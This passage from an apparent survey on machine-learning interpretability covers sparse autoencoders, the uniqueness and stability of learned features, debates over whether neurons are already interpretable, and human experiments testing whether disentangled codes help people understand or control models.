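The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero. It includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

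With the three directions above, the activations (2, 0) equal 2A, but they also equal 3A + B + C. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the first has a penalty of 2λ and the second 5λ, so training favours the one with a single feature. The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate how strong the feature is. If the SAE uses A alone with strength f, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2 rather than at 2. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

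This approach relies on sparsity as the inductive bias for selecting one of the many solutions that fit. It uses no prior and does not penalize dependence between latents.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each one, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2 percent of the features in the smallest SAE never became active, compared with 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. The largest therefore had about 12 million features that became active, roughly four times as many as the middle one, although it was eight times the size.

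One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm or errors in code. To justify a feature's name, Templeton and colleagues required evidence that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. They met both criteria for a number of features, but they chose the ones they studied most closely partly because those were easy to interpret. They acknowledge that they lack a rigorous way to tell whether the features capture the model's actual computations. The reconstruction also misses up to 35 percent of the variance.

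### Tests with known concepts

RAVEL, a test that Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, is a stricter check that uses known facts. It measures whether an experimenter can change one fact inside a language model without changing related ones. For example, a model should complete "The city of Paris is located in the country of" with "France". The experimenter runs the same sentence with Tokyo, copies the features that carry the country into the run about Paris, and checks whether the model now answers "Japan". The model should still place Paris in Europe and give its language as French. Both requirements are needed because doing nothing would leave the continent and language intact, and copying all of Tokyo's activations would change the country along with everything else.

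The SAEBench suite, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, includes RAVEL and also measures how well a single latent predicts a concept. Another of its measures is absorption, which occurs when other latents represent part of a concept that one main latent should represent. For example, a latent for cities might stay at zero for Paris because a separate Paris latent already represents it.

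A latent can be good at detecting a concept without being good for editing it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports SAEBench results for SAEs trained with different amounts of data. One SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Its best single latents predicted concepts with an accuracy of 0.81, and it scored 0.64 on RAVEL, which tests editing. With 1 percent of the data, the accuracy fell to 0.76 but the RAVEL score rose slightly to 0.66.

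SAEs can also use far more than one latent per concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used SAEBench's procedure for finding the smallest set of latents that controls a city's country. Out of 65,536 latents, the procedure selected 12,900 in an SAE with the ReLU design above and 2,828 in a TopK SAE, whereas one latent per country would be about 200. These counts could be too high, since the procedure may keep some unnecessary latents. But they suggest that even if every latent responded to only one thing, which DCI would score as high disentanglement, completeness could still be very low because the property "country" is spread over so many latents.

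### Changing one feature at a time

If a latent has a fixed meaning, one might expect changing it to have a fixed effect. Hoang and colleagues tested this by removing the same latent in many contexts. They encoded and decoded the model's activations with the SAE, then ran the rest of the model on the result. They repeated this with the latent set to zero and recorded how the scores for every possible next token changed. They used the unedited reconstruction as the baseline, instead of the original activations, so that the SAE's own errors would not count as effects of the latent.

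If removing a latent always had the same effect, the resulting changes would all point in one direction. Such consistency was rare in all three sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs tested. Latents that encoded a city's country had structured effects more often, though usually along several directions. The effects of latents involved in copying or following rules were mostly scattered.

A latent can show this scatter without mixing concepts. In one of the tasks, a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat whatever word followed it the first time. A latent that helps with copying should favour "enlarged" in one prompt and some other word in the next. Its function is the same in both, but someone who knew only the label "copying" would also have to read the prompt to predict the next word. This matters for Whitney's demanding version of interpretability, in which a person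 has to predict what a change will do.

Superposition causes a different problem, because directly changing one feature also changes the features that overlap with it. In the three-feature example, adding 1 to A lowers the projections onto B and C by 0.5 each. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) derives a limit on how much such an edit can differ from an ideal one that changes only the intended feature. Part of the limit grows with the sum of the squared cosines between the edited feature and all the others, which is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 in this example.

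No choice of directions can bring this sum to zero for every feature if there are more features than dimensions. A result called the Welch bound implies that, for d features in m dimensions, the average sum is at least

d/m − 1

For three features in two dimensions, this minimum is 0.5, which the example already achieves. With 16 times as many features as dimensions, the average sum is at least 15. A sum this large can still be harmless if it is spread over thousands of features, each with a tiny overlap, and few of them are active.

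Miller and colleagues tried to get closer to this limit by adding a penalty on overlapping directions. They fine-tuned a TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B with the penalty, placed it in the middle of the model, then fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. Accuracy on a standard set of such problems did not change significantly. In one test, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with a feature for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages of letters a year. Across twelve features for first names, a stronger penalty made edits more isolated.

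First names are probably among the easiest things to swap without affecting arithmetic, though. Miller and colleagues also retrained the language model, so their result is closer to the older approach of training for separation than to finding separate features in an unmodified model.

### Whether the features are unique

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learned substantially different features. A laboratory that trains its own SAE on a model should be able to find the latents another laboratory has named there, but it often cannot. Unsupervised VAEs had the same weakness.

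Ghosh and colleagues tested whether more data helps by training SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and comparing each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired each SAE's latents one to one with the reference's, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent had a counterpart if it had the same partner in both pairings. For a strict match, its encoder and decoder directions also each had to be within about 45 degrees of the partner's (a cosine above 0.7). The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B.

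| SAE design | Activations | Same counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Latents paired as counterparts can respond to different things if they don't strictly match. In one pair with low similarity, the first latent responded to the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical formatting and subscripts. Reconstruction quality doesn't reveal such differences. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million activations reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference SAE, although at most 28 percent of their latents strictly matched.

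Agreement between independent runs may be even lower. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs. This is very unlikely to happen by chance among many thousands of latents, so the runs probably started from the same initial weights.

Some of this disagreement may be less serious than it looks. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gleb Gerasimov and others, who found that features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and fall into groups that span the same subspace in every run. Two runs could represent position in the same plane but with different axes, as the two codes for dSprites do. The group would then be reproducible even though its individual latents were not, so naming single latents would still be a problem.

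Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out when the answer should be unique. They define an SAE as identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary of directions and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. Both parts are necessary, because a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activations contains the directions right, up and the two diagonals, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The activations (3, 1) are then

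3 × right + 1 × up

but also

2.83 × first diagonal + 1.41 × second diagonal

Both codes reconstruct the input exactly using two features, so the training objective of a TopK SAE with k = 2 doesn't favor either. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries always allow a second encoder that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different features for some inputs.

Their remedy is a condition on the dictionary. For any code z that uses only features from two codes seen in the data, the decoded vector Dz must have almost the same length as z:

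(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖²

The example violates this condition because subtracting the second code from the first gives (3, 1, −2.83, −1.41), which has a squared length of 20 but decodes to zero. If δ is small, two observed codes that differ this much cannot decode to the same activations.

Uniqueness also requires good reconstruction, enough data and enough variety in which features occur together. For every feature in the dictionary, there must be two codes that share only that feature, so no two features can always appear together. The guarantee for unannotated pairs of images had a similar requirement about shared factors. Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK SAE to fit the theory better, for example by allowing negative strengths, so that one feature can represent both a direction and its opposite. Their versions reconstructed activations more accurately and were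 more stable between runs.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that stability is a much weaker property than correctness. By their definition, an SAE that found the same mixture of two concepts every time would be perfectly identifiable. The usual scores can't rule out such mixtures either, since SAEs with partly random components scored almost as well as trained ones in tests by Korznikov and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists duplicated, absorbed and unstable features among the known failures of SAEs.

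### Whether neurons need separating at all

All this effort rests on the assumption that a language model's own neurons are too mixed to interpret, and the evidence for that once looked strong. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, citing one in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the single-layer language model that the study examined, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A separate OpenAI project that year could explain only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model.

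In October 2026, Cammarata, who had contributed to that work, reversed his view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the classic examples were misread and that most neurons can be understood directly. He now describes the neuron that responds to cats and cars as a detector of V shapes. Consistent with this description, the neuron also responds to fox faces and pointed flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

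Cammarata also trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while neurons in larger versions distinguished kinds of car. This counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated things together when they run short of neurons, because the small versions should then have had the strangest mixtures. After changes to the architecture alone, he found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network.

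For language models, Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate from Qwen3-32B, an open model, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one function.

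The definition of "one thing" is the weakest part of the claim. Cammarata thinks that many neurons that seem to mix concepts branched out during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the first and last share no sequence of letters, and someone who knew it as the "iy" neuron would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

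The increase from 1.7 percent in 2023 to 90 percent is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the models and criteria differ, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. A closer comparison is a new audit of GPT-2 XL, the same model studied in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons. Since the model didn't change, the increase must come from better tools, looser criteria or both.

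Prediction is a better test than counting meanings, since a description vague enough to fit anything should predict poorly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, used AI agents to describe neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This comparison is easy because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activations with simulated ones. For strong activations, this undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone.

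A description can predict a neuron's activations well even if the neuron has more than one meaning. If a neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, the description can list both. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but claim only that a neuron's important activations have a few functions that fit in a short description. They also set aside weak activations, because removing the weakest 92.2 percent raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9 percent. Activation strength may also matter for editing. Haider (2026) found in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that changing a neuron only within a certain range of activation disturbed other concepts much less than switching it off.

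Independent groups have reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced which units a model uses for a task and found that descriptions based on neurons were as sparse as those based on SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied what each neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This count would miss a neuron that contributes one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one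 in others.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually has to lose many neurons before it gets a fact wrong, although these neurons mostly represent related concepts. Here too, each unit may have one meaning while each fact depends on many units. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries about such combinations. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with another neuron, so a complete list of neuron labels might not fully describe the model.

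Even if most neurons turn out to have one main function, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Across all layers, neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular, and the Welch bound applies to them as it does to an SAE's dictionary. Evidence that neurons are readable therefore weakens the case for using SAEs on neurons much more than the case for using them on the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained theirs.

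In practice, the choice may depend on which units work better. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen without extra training steered models about as well as trained methods. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search. Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from trying to break whole networks into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words.

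## Experiments with people

Few researchers have tested whether people find disentangled codes easier to interpret, and the existing experiments measure different abilities. In some, participants had to control a model by changing its latents. In others, they had to work out which properties of an image a classifier bases its decisions on, or just recognise the pattern that a feature responds to. Someone may recognise that a feature responds to wheels, for example, without knowing whether a classifier relies on it or how the picture would change if the feature were stronger.

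### Controlling a model with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, ran the most direct test. Participants saw two pictures generated by the same model from different latent values, and had one slider for each latent. Moving a slider immediately changed the first picture, and participants tried to make it match the second. The screen showed how closely the pictures agreed, and a question counted as solved at 90 percent agreement. Participants could skip a question after actively trying for 30 seconds.

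For dSprites, with x and x′ as the two pictures, the agreement was

1 − Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / Σᵢ (|xᵢ| + |x′ᵢ|)

where the sums run over the pixels. Two hearts of 400 white pixels each reach 90 percent if they share 360 pixels, because 80 pixels then differ out of a total of 800. If the hearts don't overlap, the agreement is zero however close together they are. Someone who only watches the percentage therefore gets no guidance until the shapes touch, while someone who knows which sliders set the position can bring them together straight away.

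The researchers also made a second dataset, Sinelines, of curves with 64 points. Each curve adds a straight line to a wave:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

On each dataset, the study compared an autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose latents were the true factors. This third model was the formula that generates the data for Sinelines, and a decoder trained to draw the images from their factors for dSprites. Fifteen people from the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk attempted five questions with each of the three models, in random order, and rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

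| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

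On both datasets, people solved more questions with the models that had higher disentanglement scores. On dSprites, the 15 participants solved about 11 of their 75 questions with the autoencoder and about 56 with the true factors.

The scores don't capture everything that mattered to the participants, though. The two VAEs had the same DCI disentanglement, but people found the dSprites one almost as hard as the autoencoder and the Sinelines one about as easy as the true factors. Three people thought aloud in a pilot study, and their comments suggest a reason. In the Sinelines VAE, one latent controlled the slope and another the height, and a participant quickly worked out both. In the dSprites VAE, two latents moved the shape diagonally. Another participant noticed this but still found it confusing and had to experiment.

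Those diagonal latents resemble the sum-and-difference code, which looked easy to interpret because simple arithmetic undoes it. The comparison isn't exact, because the VAE's latents also moved the shape nonlinearly. One participant's comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that people can describe a mixed latent correctly and still have trouble using it.

### Guessing a latent from still pictures

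Ross and colleagues compared the slider task with one that is closer to how researchers usually inspect a code. Participants saw a single picture and said whether a certain latent was low, medium or high. To help them, one version of the task showed latent traversals and another showed example pictures grouped by level. Each person answered two questions per latent, and guessing would get 33 percent of them right on average.

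This task did not show a clear difference between the models. With example pictures, accuracy on dSprites was 61 percent for the autoencoder, 76 percent for the VAE and 75 percent for the true factors. On Sinelines, the autoencoder had the highest accuracy at 81 percent, compared with 67 percent for the VAE and 65 percent for the true factors. None of these differences was significant after correction for the number of tests.

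Participants could answer without understanding a latent by looking for the group of examples that most resembled the picture. One participant described this as "blind trust" in "visual matching". On Sinelines, the autoencoder's examples within each level sometimes looked so alike that matching was trivial.

Some questions about the true factors were almost impossible to answer from a still picture. Rotation and phase wrap around, so their low and high values look nearly the same, and a wave's frequency is hard to see when its amplitude is close to zero. People were almost always right about shape and size but did little better than chance on rotation and phase.

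In the traversals, people identified vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with horizontal position, probably because the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures. Traversals are the usual evidence that a code is interpretable, but when people used them on dSprites, they were not clearly more accurate with the true factors, which are perfectly disentangled, than with the autoencoder (60 versus 56 percent).

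This doesn't show that every test with still pictures would fail. Ross and colleagues designed this one as a contrast to their own method, so it shows one latent at a time and gives feedback only after each answer. The slider task gives constant feedback and lets people learn what the latents do as they go.

### Handwritten digits

The researchers then used the slider task on MNIST, where nobody knows the true factors. They showed each model to a different group of 15 people, who attempted seven questions with a target of 75 percent agreement. All the models in the table had five continuous latents.

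| Model | Questions solved | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 73% | 3.4 |

The semi-supervised model was trained with digit labels, and participants could choose the digit with buttons. InfoGAN also had buttons, for the categories it had learned without labels.

Ten students also used three of the models while thinking aloud, and could type a name next to each slider. They often gave similar names to the semi-supervised model's latents. For one latent they wrote "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR Skew", "Rotation" and "rotate". Several names for β-TCVAE's latents described one digit turning into another, such as "6-7", which accurately describes a latent that mixes a digit's identity with its style. Most of the autoencoder's latents got one name or none.

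One student felt they could understand what some of β-TCVAE's sliders did but couldn't find agreed words to describe it. This fits Whitney's view that predicting a latent's effect is separate from naming it.

Students who understood the sliders knew which one to move and in which direction. The others moved the sliders one at a time, or at random, and watched for the percentage to rise. One said this took so little thought that you could hold a conversation while doing it. Students therefore solved some questions more through patience than understanding, which may be how people solved 38 percent of the questions with the autoencoder.

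### Weaknesses of the slider experiments

With 15 people per group, only large differences are convincing. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 435 and required a p-value below 0.00011. On dSprites and Sinelines, the only difference in questions solved that meets this threshold is between the autoencoder and the true factors. The difference between the autoencoder and the VAE does not, with p-values of 0.0009 and 0.002. On MNIST, even the difference between the autoencoder and the semi-supervised model misses the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0006, although the semi-supervised model's smaller errors during the attempts do meet it.

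This correction is strict because many of the 435 tests measure closely related things, so there may be an effect even where a result narrowly misses significance. But Ross and colleagues also conclude that methods that improve disentanglement on artificial data improve interpretability on real data. That claim depends mainly on how β-TCVAE compares with the models without its penalty. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, β-TCVAE's advantage has a p-value of about 0.01 over the autoencoder and about 0.05 over the VAE, before any correction. The semi-supervised model's digit buttons came from labels, so its success is better evidence for training on named concepts than for separating factors without supervision.

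Exclusions were also uneven. On MNIST, the researchers left out anyone who solved none of the seven questions. In versions with ten continuous latents, they kept 88 percent of the people who used the semi-supervised model but only 42 percent of those who used the autoencoder. The remaining participants solved 71 and 35 percent of the questions, respectively. These figures fall to about 62 and 15 percent if everyone excluded is counted as having solved nothing, so the exclusions probably hid part of the difference. They also made the groups harder to compare, since the people who remained in the autoencoder group may have been unusually persistent.

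Another explanation for the results is that some models produce less varied pictures. The starting picture and the target both come from the model, so they would be easier to match by luck if the model had little variety. A large reconstruction error could be a sign of this, and the error was largest for the model with the true factors on dSprites and for β-TCVAE on MNIST. But the semi-supervised model reconstructed digits better than β-TCVAE and was still easier to use, and the true factors were easiest to use on Sinelines, where their reconstruction was perfect. People also improved most consistently over successive questions with the true factors and the semi-supervised model, as we would expect if they were learning what the sliders meant.

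However, the true factors differ from the autoencoder's latents both in being separated and in having their sizes in order, and nobody tested a code with scrambled sizes. The experiment therefore shows that people benefit from having the true factors in their natural order, but not how much of the benefit comes from separation alone.

Students also found the semi-supervised model harder to understand when it had more latents, rating their understanding at 3.6 out of 5 with five continuous latents but only 2.4 with ten. A sparse autoencoder for a language model may have millions of latents, and Ross and colleagues expect the task to become overwhelming with many tens or hundreds, unless people can group them or only need a few at a time.

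### Explaining a classifier's decisions

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could say why a model made a decision, which Ross and colleagues' participants never had to do. It used artificial images of animals made from eight blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards and a "Stretchy" has them moved outwards, but in some images the legs are too close to halfway between these positions to tell which animal it is. In those cases colour gives a clue, because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks is also related to the type of animal, but only when the legs already make the type clear enough. The background and the animal's posture are unrelated to its type.

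The researchers trained a neural network to tell the animals apart, which it did with 96.7 percent accuracy. They then changed one property at a time to see which ones the network relied on. Changing the legs reversed 41.7 percent of its predictions, colour 7.1 percent, block shape 3.9 percent and background 2.6 percent. Bending the animal reversed 3.6 percent, almost as many as block shape, but it shifted the network's output in either direction at random, while changes in block shape tended to shift it in a consistent direction. The correct answer was therefore that legs, colour and block shape were relevant, while background and posture were not.

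Each of 240 participants saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of the five properties was relevant to the network:

- The simplest explanation was a grid of 50 images in five columns, ordered by how strongly the network favoured each animal.
- Concept-based explanations showed example images for five directions in the network's activations, with the matching regions highlighted.
- Counterfactual explanations showed how an animal would have to change for the network to change its prediction.

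To make the counterfactuals, the researchers used a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into features z = φ(x) and classifies them with a list of weights w. Adding a multiple of w to the features shifts the prediction, and inverting the network turns the result back into an image:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers, 192 participants remained. The table shows how many judged each property correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent.

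| Property | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| Overall | 81% | 85% | 32% |

The concepts misled people. About four in five participants who saw them thought the background mattered, and most thought the legs did not. The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, so people couldn't tell from them whether the network was using the animal's legs, colour or shape. Any method that explains a feature by marking its location has this problem when several factors affect the same pixels.

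The counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the grid overall. They helped people notice the legs and colour but made them worse at judging the background. People made this mistake because the background also changed slightly along each row of images, by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.662 for the legs. In their written answers, 21 participants mentioned the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. A small impurity that hardly affects a disentanglement score can therefore mislead people.

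Each row of counterfactuals also changed the legs, colour and shape together, much like a traversal of an entangled latent. Most people still identified all three as relevant. People may be able to understand a mixed change when they only have to list what changes, even if it would be hard to use as a slider.

Some of the mistakes came from how people reasoned. Many participants assumed that a relevant property had to be decisive in every image, so they concluded from a single blue Stretchy that colour was irrelevant. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, and a cleaner code would not correct their assumption.

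None of the explanations used a disentangled representation, so the experiment doesn't test disentanglement directly. But it suggests a better comparison for testing claims that disentangled latents explain decisions. The grid needs only images and the network's outputs, and neither more elaborate method clearly beat it. An explanation based on disentangled latents would have to help people more than the grid does, and more than an equally detailed explanation based on entangled latents.

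### Recognising what a feature responds to

Studies of large vision networks usually use an easier task. Researchers show participants images that strongly activate a neuron or feature and test whether they can see what the images have in common. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used this approach with 481 people and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They compared individual neurons with directions found by dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

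*Local vs distributed representations* (2024), an earlier version of the paper that covers only ResNet50, describes the procedure. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. For each of 80 neurons, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, split the network's activations for those images into several directions, and used the direction that was most often the strongest. If a neuron mixes unrelated patterns, this method should isolate one of them.

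People recognised the right image more often for dictionary directions than for neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. In most layers, removing a dictionary direction also lowered the network's score for the image's class more than removing a neuron did, so the network relied more on the dictionary directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey et al., 2025) reports a similar advantage for principal components over neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier.

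These results are evidence against Cammarata's view that neurons are already a good unit for interpretation, but they don't refute it, because a neuron can be harder to recognise than a dictionary direction and still have one describable function. The 2024 version also cautions that recognising a common pattern in a set of images is only a loose proxy for interpretability, since people may group images correctly without being able to say what they have in common.

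The task also has a shortcut. If the nine weakly activating images all show monkeys and one of the new images is a monkey, people can choose the other one without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Without the shortcut, participants should have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, another image model. ResNet-50 had looked easier to interpret in earlier results for the original task, with 83 percent against 80 percent for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 had the larger gap between its scores on the two versions of the task.

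The shortcut could also affect the comparison of neurons with dictionary directions. In one of the 2024 experiments, the researchers tried to block the shortcut by choosing weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. The dictionary directions kept their advantage, but the researchers considered this control only partly successful.

### Pointing to features and describing them

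The main experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. Participants saw nine images that activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and a computer-generated image that activated it strongly. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in their own words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

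The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Two of the transformers were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, trained on images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3) or on images paired with text (CLIP and SigLIP). In the table, a click score of 50 means a click on a place with average activation, and 100 means a click on the most active place. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model. The last column is the share of features that also appeared when the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder from another random seed.

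| Model | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) | Features found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 | 80% |
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 | 65% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 | 50% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 | 51% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 | 77% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 | 84% |

All these features came from a method that is meant to give each feature one meaning, but some models' features were much easier to understand than others'. DINOv2's features were the most reproducible between random seeds, but people were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were. People were nevertheless more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features than of any other model's. Reproducibility and participants' confidence are therefore poor substitutes for testing what participants can do.

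ViT-B had higher click and agreement scores than all four foundation models, which were about the same size as ViT-S or larger. This may partly be because the researchers selected the features that mattered most for sorting images into ImageNet's object categories, which could favour models trained to name objects.

Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's interpretability is unrelated to its performance, but six models are too few to establish this. With six, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The correlation between how well a model divided images into labelled regions and how well people's descriptions fitted its features was −0.77, which could be chance or a real trade-off.

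The clearest predictor was the size of the image area a feature responded to. Models with more localised features had higher click scores (a correlation of 0.91), and people's descriptions of those features also fitted the images better (0.99). The second result suggests that localised features are easier to understand, not just easier to click on. A feature that is active over half a landscape may respond to one property, but the image gives a person little evidence of which one.

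*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) compared DINOv2 with a version trained further on people's judgements of which images look alike. Among 119 participants, the median click score was 71.2 for the original and 86.8 for the retrained version. DINOv3 scored 78.1, which was not significantly different from DINOv2. The further training lowered classification accuracy from 84 to 77 percent.

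Because both versions started from the same model, comparing them gives better evidence that training affected interpretability than comparing unrelated models would. However, across the six models in the larger study, agreement with the same kind of similarity judgement did not predict interpretability. The researchers also observed that retraining made features more local, which may be the main reason it helped. If so, a model can become easier to interpret without any change in how well its factors are separated.

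### Ratings of concept names

Some papers on new methods include smaller studies in which people rate the concepts. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) had five people judge how consistent each of about 1,000 sparse autoencoder features was, and most received high ratings. Such ratings record impressions, and people can be confident about features that they can't locate or describe consistently, as happened with DINOv2.

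In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) present CEDAR, a method that looks for a rotation of a vision–language model's image code that packs most of the information about each image into a few coordinates. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it adds no dimensions. CEDAR then names each coordinate after the word whose code is closest to it. If a rotation is enough to produce readable coordinates, superposition was not the main cause of the entanglement.

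Three studies tested CEDAR with people, and their results are shown only in charts. In the first, 23 people compared lists of five concepts for eight images and tended to prefer CEDAR's lists to those from a sparse autoencoder. In the second, 22 people chose the relevant concepts from mixed lists and selected more of CEDAR's. In the third, 21 people rated captions written by a language model. They rated captions based on a few of CEDAR's coordinates almost as highly as captions based on the complete code, but gave mostly low ratings to captions based on a few coordinates of the original, unrotated code.

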